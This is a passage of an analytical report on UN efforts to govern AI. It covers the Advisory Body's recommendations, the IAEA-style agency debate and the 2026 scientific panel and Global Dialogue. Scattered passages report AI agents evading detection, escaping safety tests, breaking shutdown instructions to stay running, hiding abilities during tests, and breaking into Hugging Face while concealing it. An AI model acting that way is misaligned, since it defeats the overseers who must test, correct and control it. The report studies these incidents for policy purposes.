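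The body proposed the data framework because the supply of training data was unequal. In health care, about half of the leading datasets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. The framework would set common principles for recording where training data comes from and how developers may use it, and would offer model contracts for sharing data across borders. It would also support data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people who own it. The body did not ask for a binding treaty or new legal rights over data.

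The AI office was meant to coordinate the UN's own work on AI. A survey of UN organisations had found 50 documents on AI governance, produced by different agencies without an overall strategy. The small office would report to and advise the Secretary-General, support the other six proposals, and keep in touch with companies and researchers. It would concentrate on civilian uses of AI.

The seven recommendations largely do not cover military AI. In a separate passage, the body said that machines should not make decisions to kill, backed Guterres's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and wanted controls to keep powerful AI systems away from terrorists and criminals.

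### How much of the package dealt with each concern

The wording of the recommendations allows a rough division into catastrophic risk, human rights and development, though the members did not group their proposals this way.

| Recommendation | Catastrophic risk | Human rights | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Occasional reports on new risks | – | Quarterly digests on the Goals |
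| Policy dialogue | Voluntary reports of serious incidents | A stated aim | A stated aim |
| Standards exchange | Standards for evaluating systems | – | – |
| Capacity network | – | Training for officials | Main purpose |
| Global fund | Tools for testing models | – | Main purpose |
| Data framework | – | Accountability for training data | Help for local AI industries |
| AI office | Support for the others | Support for the others | Support for the others |

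Five of the seven directly address development, the only concern for which the body worked out a budget. Three directly address human rights. None has reducing catastrophic risk as its stated purpose, although four could help to reduce it. For example, a better way of measuring what models can do would make it easier to find out whether they help with biological weapons.

The report comes closest to the companies' warnings in a list of possible tasks for the AI office, where the body suggested that an early priority for the policy dialogue should be "the articulation of risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions". Risk thresholds set how dangerous a model must be before a government or company acts. The Hiroshima code had none. If states had agreed on some, this could have mattered more for catastrophic risk than the rest of the package combined, but the report includes the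 idea only as one of many suggestions.

The final report's recommendations cover only part of the interim report's list of functions. The panel, the dialogue and the standards exchange correspond to the first three functions, and the network, the fund and the data framework to the next two. Voluntary incident reporting was the only part of the sixth function that became a recommendation, and no recommendation covered the seventh. Monitoring, emergency response and enforcement matter most in a catastrophe, and they are also the functions that require states to give up some control.

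The four questions therefore give these results for the final report.

| Question | Catastrophic risk | Human rights | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the body name the harm or need? | Briefly, and extinction only as a fear of others | Yes, in detail | Yes, with figures |
| Did it give anyone a duty? | No | No new one, but it restated existing law | No, contributions would be voluntary |
| Would anyone check? | The panel would watch for new risks | States could compare their policies | The fund would monitor its own results |
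| Would anything follow from failure? | No | No | No |

An advisory body could not impose duties, so the last row is weak evidence of its members' effort. Comparing their recommendations is more informative. They asked states to finance a fund and could likewise have asked them to report serious incidents, leaving the decision to the states, but they asked only for voluntary sharing.

### Objections and replies

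Some critics thought the advisory body was proposing too much. In its comments on the interim report, the US government called any proposal for new panels, funds or other mechanisms premature. It argued that the IPCC succeeded because scientists already agreed on much about the climate. AI researchers, it said, disagree even about what counts as evidence, so an AI panel's conclusions would reflect "the particular intuitions of the selected experts". The United States also wanted to leave standards to existing organisations and development work to agencies such as the UN Development Programme.

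The body kept the panel and the fund but changed its plans in ways that partly answered this objection. The panel's yearly report would cover uncertainties as well as points of agreement, which a panel can do before scientists agree. An account of what experts dispute, and why, would have been useful to governments that had just heard Zeng and the American delegation describe the dangers so differently. The standards exchange would have brought existing organisations together without replacing them. The American point about funds was stronger, as the body's own evidence shows.

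The UN AI Advisory Body looked at the Joint SDG Fund, which pays for UN projects in support of the Sustainable Development Goals and received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Private companies had given it $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. The lower estimate for the AI fund is about six times what the existing fund raised in 2023, and the body named no government or company that had promised to contribute. It pointed out that the sum was less than 1 percent of private investment in AI in 2023. That shows the world could afford the fund, but affordability was never the main obstacle to development aid. The body also said that companies could give computing time, models and training instead of cash.

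The body knew of a company in a developing country that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a language model. Even a full fund of $350 million would pay for only five such runs. The body accepted this limit and described the aim as "putting a floor under the AI divide", without promising that poorer countries would catch up.

A more serious doubt is whether AI was what these countries lacked most. In August 2024 the envoy's office surveyed about 120 experts, only on AI's benefits, and asked when it would have a major positive effect on the Sustainable Development Goals. Forty-six percent expected this within three years in richer countries, but only 21 percent did for poorer ones. Of thirteen obstacles holding poorer countries back, respondents rated weak technological and communications infrastructure highest and the lack of international governance and standards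 lowest. According to the interim report, more than 2.6 billion people were still offline. The body supported investment in electricity and internet access, but its own recommendations were for what is built on top of them.

On human rights, *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye, 2024) found the interim principles too abstract to govern anything. Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, praised the reference to international law but noted that the members never mentioned the UN's human rights office. They also acknowledged that privacy can conflict with wider access to data without saying which should prevail. He asked them to pick specific harms, such as AI-made election disinformation, and explain which rules of international law apply and who could enforce them. He also questioned how compatible national rules would help if the problem was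 that a few companies held too much power, and why nobody had mentioned competition law.

The final report is better on several of these points. The members wrote that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance", gave the human rights office a part in work on standards and in staffing the AI office, and cited the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. They defended compatible rules as a way to stop countries from lowering their standards to attract companies. They suggested discussing competition law but left its enforcement to national and regional authorities. But the report did not meet Kaye's main request. Someone wrongly denied a loan or a visa by an AI system would still not learn from the seven recommendations where to complain. Many of the groups the body consulted had asked for ways to hold companies responsible and compensate victims, and some wanted a new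 institution with "muscle and teeth".

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a British digital policy and human rights group, was more sympathetic to the advisory body's work in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). GPD had supported the members during the year and saw their work as a possible opening for the UN to coordinate the many separate efforts on AI, a modest but realistic ambition for a body without powers.

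Kaye also praised the interim report for turning attention from "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools" to harms already happening. Anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously will see that choice as a fault, and the body's own reports contain much of the argument for that view. The body warned in the interim report against using uncertainty as a reason for inaction. It observed in the final report that AI develops so quickly, and is so opaque, that waiting for a threat to emerge might leave no time to respond. Yet its proposals for dealing with such a threat were to study it, discuss it and share information about it voluntarily.

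The body had two replies. First, its recommendations were for the near term and followed the available evidence, and in 2024 there was little evidence of AI systems escaping control. Second, it had heard in its consultations that monitoring and enforcement would need treaties first, and that governments were reluctant to create an expensive new organisation. The second reply is a good reason not to have proposed inspectors, but it does not explain why the panel had to write about the Sustainable Development Goals every three months while having no regular duty to report on loss of control or on weapons. Such a duty would have cost very little and required no treaty.

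There is still a reasonable case for focusing on present harms. A government that cannot stop a biased welfare system is unlikely to control a runaway AI system, and institutions that start with everyday problems may be better prepared for more serious ones. But this works only if the institutions can expand quickly when needed, and the advisory body left the decision to expand them to the same states that had shown little interest in doing so.

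It is unclear how far the members agreed on any of this. Both reports carry a notice that they represent "a majority consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This let a group that included an OpenAI executive, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner and Chinese and Russian academics publish at all, and it was a reasonable compromise given how different the members were. It also makes it hard to tell why the reports say little about some subjects, because the members did not publish who disagreed or about what. Extinction may have a small place in the final report because most members thought it unlikely, because they thought governments would not listen, or because company members objected.

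## The proposal for an international AI agency

The advisory body also had to consider whether the world needs an international agency for AI. Guterres had publicly supported the idea in June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI proposed it in a blog post.

### From a company's blog to the Security Council

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project under major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for energy and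 medicine and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

The proposed agency would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and limit how widely they may deploy a system. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it.

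OpenAI wanted no licences or audits for models well below the threshold, and it compared the risks of existing AI systems to those of other internet technologies. This suited a company that sold such systems, but it also made the proposal more realistic, because an agency that judged bias or political speech would have to settle questions on which Washington and Beijing disagree. OpenAI therefore wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say.

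Guterres took up the idea on 12 June, at a press briefing on hatred and lies on digital platforms. He said he would be "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He praised the IAEA as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". When a reporter asked for details, he said that only member states could create such a body.

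At the same briefing, Guterres warned that rules for fast-moving technology may be out of date a day after governments set them. For most of the field he preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding norms that people could keep revising. That preference fits badly with the IAEA model, because the agency's inspectors get their access from binding agreements. Guterres also said that fear of a future catastrophe should not distract from the harm digital technology was already doing.

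On 18 July Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some unnamed member states for a new UN entity on AI. He now named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IPCC, the climate science panel. According to the Council's record, he wanted the entity to spread AI's benefits, reduce present and future risks, and run "internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also provide expertise to governments that lacked it and support work on AI tools for development. His proposal was broader than OpenAI's, which covered one kind of danger.

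### Three models

The three institutions do very different jobs. The advisory body later compared them in its final report.

| Model | Main work | Why governments go along | An AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites and materials | Binding agreements, help with nuclear energy, the threat of Security Council action | Inspectors visit the largest AI developers |
| ICAO | Sets safety and security standards for aviation | Countries can restrict market access for those that fall short | Countries admit only models that pass common tests |
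| IPCC | Assesses climate research | It asks them for no change in policy | Scientists regularly assess AI's capabilities and risks |

The IPCC model was the easiest to copy because governments can accept a scientific report without giving up any control. It was also the only one of the three models that the UN later followed closely.

Aviation is a better fit for an industry of private companies. Experts from industry and government write ICAO's standards, national authorities apply them, and a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. An AI developer that wanted customers in fifty countries would similarly have a strong reason to pass a common test. But the UN AI Advisory Body pointed out that aviation technology is well established and that civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, neither of which is true of general-purpose AI. The incentive of market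 access also doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories or that somebody puts online for free.

Only the IAEA model includes international inspectors, so it is the one that people usually mean when they propose an agency for AI.

### Four steps of nuclear safeguards, tried on AI

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material, called safeguards, follow a procedure with four main steps. According to the advisory body, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements.

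States declare their nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. For AI, they could declare their largest data centres and the training runs that companies plan there. This looks feasible because there are few such sites and they are enormous. Deciding what must be declared is harder, because enriched uranium is dangerous for known physical reasons, whereas developers may discover what a model can do only after training it. A threshold based on computing power avoids this problem, since developers know roughly how much they will use before they start.

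Under the IAEA's system of nuclear accounting, operators record every gain, loss and transfer of material, and inspectors look for anything missing. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounting works because material that leaves one store must turn up somewhere else. It fails for the weights of an AI model, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. It could work for the specialised chips that train and run models.

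Nuclear inspectors visit sites, compare the records with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. AI inspectors would test models and read training records, but Clark told the Security Council in 2023 that no standards existed for such tests. AI systems, unlike uranium, might also behave differently when inspected. Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

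If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An AI agency could use the same route against most countries, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

The veto is part of a larger problem with the analogy. Comprehensive safeguards apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the Council's permanent members, accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would instead have to start with the most powerful countries, because companies train the most advanced models there.

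An international AI agency would have less to offer countries than the IAEA does. The UN advisory body described a "grand bargain" behind the IAEA, in which countries gain the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they will not use it for weapons. A poor country might accept inspections in exchange for computing power, but it has little AI development to inspect. The United States and China already have the technology, so each would need a different reason to open its laboratories, most likely the chance to inspect the other's. There is a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases without an international agency.

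The IAEA has had failures even in its own field. Quartz notes that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left the IAEA. In 2019, the IAEA's director general said that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

### The test in Guterres's own speech

Just before naming his three models, Guterres gave the Council three reasons why AI is hard to govern, and each weakens the comparison with the IAEA.

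Powerful models are already widely available, and inspectors cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a serious objection to an agency meant to control all AI, but a weaker one to OpenAI's version, which would have covered only future systems above a threshold. Those systems may also become widely available, so an agency might only delay their spread. The delay could still be worthwhile if it gave hospitals, power companies and governments time to prepare.

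The most damaging objection is that AI tools can move around the world while leaving very little trace, because an agency could not then keep account of them. The advisory body made a similar point about weapons, writing that nuclear arms are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while the weaponisation of AI "promises to be neither".

Private companies lead AI development, whereas the IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which control much of the material and infrastructure behind nuclear weapons. But private companies also run nuclear power stations in several countries, and their governments answer for them to the IAEA. Governments could do the same for AI developers if they first passed laws that let them demand the information. The leading role of private companies makes it harder to set up an agency quickly, but it is no reason to think one impossible.

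### Counting computers

OpenAI suggested that AI could be traced through the resources it uses, writing that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way". Anyone can copy a finished model, but training one at the frontier takes a very large number of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use as much electricity as a town. The data centres that house them are hard to hide. An agency could count the chips, follow their sale and monitor the power supply to find where the most capable new models are likely to appear.

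This is a good reply as far as it goes, and it would make declaration and part of accounting workable. It has several limits.

Inspectors could work out a data centre's computing capacity by counting its chips, but not what the chips were being used for. From outside, a cluster training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see what the computers were running, which companies treat as a trade secret and armed forces would treat as a military secret.

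The agency would also have to keep lowering its threshold. OpenAI itself wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that the number of developers is rising quickly. If a model that needs a giant cluster this year needs only a modest one in five years, the agency must either lower the threshold and inspect many more businesses or miss dangerous models.

The agency could inspect a model's training properly and still lose track of the model afterwards. For example, a company might train a model at a declared site under inspection, and an employee might then sell a copy of the weights to a buyer who runs it in a rented data centre abroad. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the buyer may never cross the threshold.

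OpenAI also wrote in its post that it was building superintelligence partly because stopping everyone from doing so would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. If so, an agency would struggle to catch a developer determined to evade it. Inspection is easier than prohibition, though, because a developer allowed to continue under supervision has less reason to hide. Counting computers would probably work reasonably well for the few companies and governments that train the largest models, as long as they mostly cooperate.

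### Who wanted an agency in 2023

None of the fifteen members of the Security Council explicitly backed a new UN agency on 18 July. Russia opposed any supranational oversight body and any attempt to apply one country's norms in another. Mozambique came closest to supporting an inspectorate. It proposed that, if there were credible evidence of existential risk, a treaty should "govern and monitor" the use of AI. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework but did not say who would enforce it. Gabon asked for UN regulation with "appropriate control mechanisms", which could mean an agency or something much weaker.

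China's position was less clear. Its ambassador said his government was willing to promote an international mechanism open to every country, but he also wanted to leave governance largely to individual countries. Britain preferred to build on existing forums, including the G7 and the OECD.

Not all American officials were hostile to strong regulation. On the day Guterres endorsed the idea of an international AI agency, Jen Easterly, head of the US cybersecurity agency, said that AI would eventually need licensing rules. In VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*, she also argued that governments that can discuss nuclear weapons with their adversaries should probably discuss AI with them too. Her argument supports negotiation, but not necessarily an international agency.

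AI companies disagreed about what governments should work on first. Clark of Anthropic did not propose an agency. He wanted reliable tests first, and warned that without them companies might capture their regulators. His position was partly compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI expected to need an agency only "eventually" and the agency's inspectors could have used Clark's tests. But Clark had the better case in 2023, when inspectors would have had no agreed way to decide whether a system passed.

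### Why the advisory body said no for the time being

In September 2024 the advisory body wrote that "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency", and that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. It had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation, and wanted to concentrate on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. It proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat instead.

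They also doubted that any existing institution could serve as a template. Early plans to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes had not succeeded. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was a better example of sharing talent and money. But it does fundamental research, and the members thought AI needed a more distributed approach. They therefore preferred to identify the functions the world needed before considering the institution.

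The comparison with the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, deserves more attention than it has received. The task force has no founding treaty, but its members review one another's performance, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The G7 could have added a similar system to the Hiroshima code. Review by other governments would have been much weaker than an IAEA inspection, but much stronger than a questionnaire that companies answer about themselves.

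The body did not rule out an agency for good. Its members said that one might become necessary if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, and gave three possible thresholds for starting formal negotiations:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

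An agency might write safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten peace or seriously violate human rights, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations, coordinate emergency responses, and promote peaceful uses. These functions are close to what OpenAI had wanted, with human rights and development added.

These thresholds are too vague to trigger anything, although thresholds are a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. A "prospect" of uncontrollable AI could mean a researcher's forecast or a laboratory accident, and many experts thought the prospect already existed when the body published its report. The members suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, but they left governments to decide whether to negotiate. Mozambique's proposal had the same weakness.

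The body's historical examples also suggest that waiting could be harmful. States first restricted chemical weapons in the Hague Conventions of 1899, but did not agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, until 1993. Biologists moved faster in 1975, when they adopted limits on gene-splicing that matched containment to the estimated risk and essentially ruled out experiments that nobody could contain. Their approach seems closer to what AI developers would need before a dangerous training run, and they did not need an agency to start.

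### Red lines

In September 2025 campaigners asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that would be banned everywhere. This was a narrower request than an agency. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, systematic human rights violations and growing difficulty in keeping AI under meaningful human control. Its more than 200 prominent supporters included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wanted the agreement by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

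The campaign did not endorse any particular red line, but CoinGeek reports that its examples included bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on social scoring and mass surveillance, and on releasing cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Red lines are easier to agree on than inspections, because a government can promise not to do something it had no plans to do. Some red lines are also hard to check. Citizens would probably notice a national system of social scoring, but a foreign inspector is unlikely to see the software that advises a president on a nuclear launch. The advisory body thought that formal red lines might eventually need a global mechanism to enforce them.

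The nuclear red line drew the most direct support from a government. That same week, Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, urged UN members to make human control over nuclear weapons a binding legal commitment, and Guterres backed a ban on AI control of them (WORLD, *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, 2025). By early December 2026 there was no sign of the wider agreement campaigners had wanted by the end of the year.

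### New calls in 2026

On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway, Finland and Singapore. They wrote that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and common standards among governments.

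The leaders also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Although they asked others only to "consider" it, this was the closest any large group of governments had come to the 2023 proposal. The new body would combine standards like ICAO's with verification like the IAEA's, and the agreed thresholds could fix the vagueness of the advisory body's version.

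The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. They include four permanent members of the Security Council and four members of the G7. The 21 signatories could still set up their own body and refuse entry to untested models, as countries can refuse unsafe aircraft. Their combined market might be large enough to influence American companies, but the body could not inspect a laboratory in California or Shenzhen without permission.

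The companies' positions had also shifted since 2023. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the governments' call echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global body. Altman told the Security Council on 23 September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. According to Xinhua, he asked for common standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing threats. These measures would be useful, but they fall short of his 2023 proposal for inspectors with the power to restrict deployment.

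Doubts about the analogy also remain. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Guterres made the same point when he said that AI leaves little trace. The United States rejects new global governance for a different reason, that it would hold back development, and better inspection technology would not address that objection.

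Guterres is leaving office after ten years, but the UN may keep considering an international AI agency. One candidate to succeed him called for rules on AI like those on nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, a deadline that falls in his successor's first year.

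Britain will preside over the G20 in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek common safeguards for increasingly capable AI. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China, India and Russia. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. In 2023 OpenAI suggested the opposite order, with national rules first and an international agency later. That order makes more sense, because international inspectors would depend on national laws for access to companies.

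## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

UN member states have set up a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, two of the advisory body's seven recommendations, more or less as proposed. Both were operating by the summer of 2026. Neither can inspect a company or instruct a government, which helps explain why states agreed on them while still arguing over an agency.

### What states took from the seven recommendations

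Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, by consensus on 22 September 2024. The UN AI Advisory Body had published its final report three days earlier, so diplomats must have learned of its main ideas during the negotiations. The body later listed what the diplomats had done with those ideas.

| Recommendation | In the Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|
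| Scientific panel | A commitment to establish it within the UN |
| Policy dialogue | A commitment to start it, alongside existing UN meetings |
| Global fund | A request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |
| AI office | A request for a proposal for an office on digital cooperation in general |
| Standards exchange | A call on standards bodies to work together |
| Data framework | A call for cooperation on representative datasets |
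| Capacity network | Not on the body's list |

States committed only to the two items that needed little money and bound nobody. The fund would have needed donors, and the United States had already said it wanted to leave standards to existing organisations. The office now exists in a broader form as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the scientific panel's secretariat.

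### The resolution of August 2025

Working out the details took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote on 26 August 2025, sets out the rules for the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a new yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. These rules are close to what the advisory body had suggested. But the Assembly dropped the body's proposed quarterly digests on the Sustainable Development Goals and asked for one report a year, plus "thematic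 briefs" whenever the panel thinks them necessary. This was an improvement because it let the scientists decide which subjects were urgent.

The panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research, and its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can tell governments that a danger exists and how strong the evidence is, but not what to do about it. The Assembly also gave it no right to see companies' test results, so it has to work from outside the companies to narrow the gap between what they and governments know.

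The Assembly also confined the panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain", a limit that became firmer during negotiations. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June 2025, used the phrase only to describe the Compact. The draft of 24 June applied it to the resolution, and the draft of 17 July applied it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The Assembly kept the July wording. Much of what worried speakers in the Security Council in 2023 is therefore outside the scope of both, including AI in nuclear command, autonomous weapons and a state's own biological weapons programme.

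The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, although the advisory body wanted it to meet twice a year. That body had also suggested that governments use the Dialogue to report serious incidents and discuss risk thresholds, but neither idea is in the resolution. The Assembly instead listed seven subjects, including safe systems, human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, which states do not negotiate.

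Neither the panel nor the Dialogue received a new budget. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited donations, which the UN must disclose. The panel has so far thanked four donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network), far fewer than the advisory body had for its shorter mandate.

Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its demand for capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United States forced a vote on another text that day but not on this one.

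### Choosing the forty members

The Secretary-General chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Eight members come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. China, Germany and the United States have two each. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a tenth of the members come from the two countries whose industries the panel most needs to understand. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

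When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, accusing the expert of close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

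A second complaint about independence came in September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Assembly had anticipated such conflicts and required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution requires the UN to publish only donations, not these disclosures. The panel's harshest publication so far is about OpenAI, so the ties have not obviously made it lenient. They could still influence which dangers it chooses to study, which outsiders could judge better if they could read the disclosures.

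### What the panel has found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a Preliminary Report on 1 July, ahead of a comprehensive one due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Its findings need no approval from the UN, unlike the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line. The panel can therefore publish faster and more bluntly, but governments have less reason to feel bound by what it writes.

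On loss of control, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was much more direct than the advisory body. It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some agents broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and may hide dangerous abilities during them. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

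On 21 September it followed this with a thematic brief about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The more serious worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they have done.

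The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. A better-secured test environment might have contained the agents whatever their goals were. The second depends on combining one incident with wider research on misaligned agents, and the panel was suitably careful about it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The brief came out two days before the Security Council met on the subject, so the panel's freedom to choose its own topics had already proved useful.

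The panel said much less about weapons. It found that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens, but listed the size of the danger among the questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence. This may accurately reflect the evidence, but it is a thin treatment of the first risk on the G7's list. The panel's coverage is further limited because it considers the misuse of biology and chemistry outside its mandate wherever it concerns the military domain.

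Cyberattacks were better documented. In a standard test that requires an AI agent to reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in about a year. Advanced models also helped defenders. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and with the models' help it fixed 423 in April 2026.

On human rights, the scientific panel covered surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and, in most detail, children. It cited an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in eleven developing countries had been turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also reported experiments in which chatbots' false claims persuaded people as effectively as true ones. It found that many systems that make decisions about people are so opaque that victims struggle to hold anyone accountable. This was close to Kaye's complaint about the advisory body.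 The panel pointed to human rights impact assessments as an existing tool, but it could not tell states to require them.

The panel's findings on unequal access are its most detailed. About 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, and 15 percent was in China. Developers train models well for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages spoken in the world. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel concluded that countries are unequal in their capacity to influence AI as well as in their access to it, because a country that depends on foreign models has little control over their safeguards.

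A second brief, on capacity-building, came out on 20 November. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that systems built for specific health and farming tasks already have documented benefits. It also found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Neglecting a language is therefore unfair and also a security problem.

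### The first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported beforehand that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference at which states agreed the UN Charter.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants at the Dialogue, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. On either count, well over half of the 118 countries that had taken part in none of the earlier initiatives outside the UN must have attended. The Dialogue thus achieved the advisory body's main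 aim for it, which was to get those countries to attend.

Its results were modest. In the summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in part, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape who benefits, and closing them will take sustained investment.
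- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must count throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

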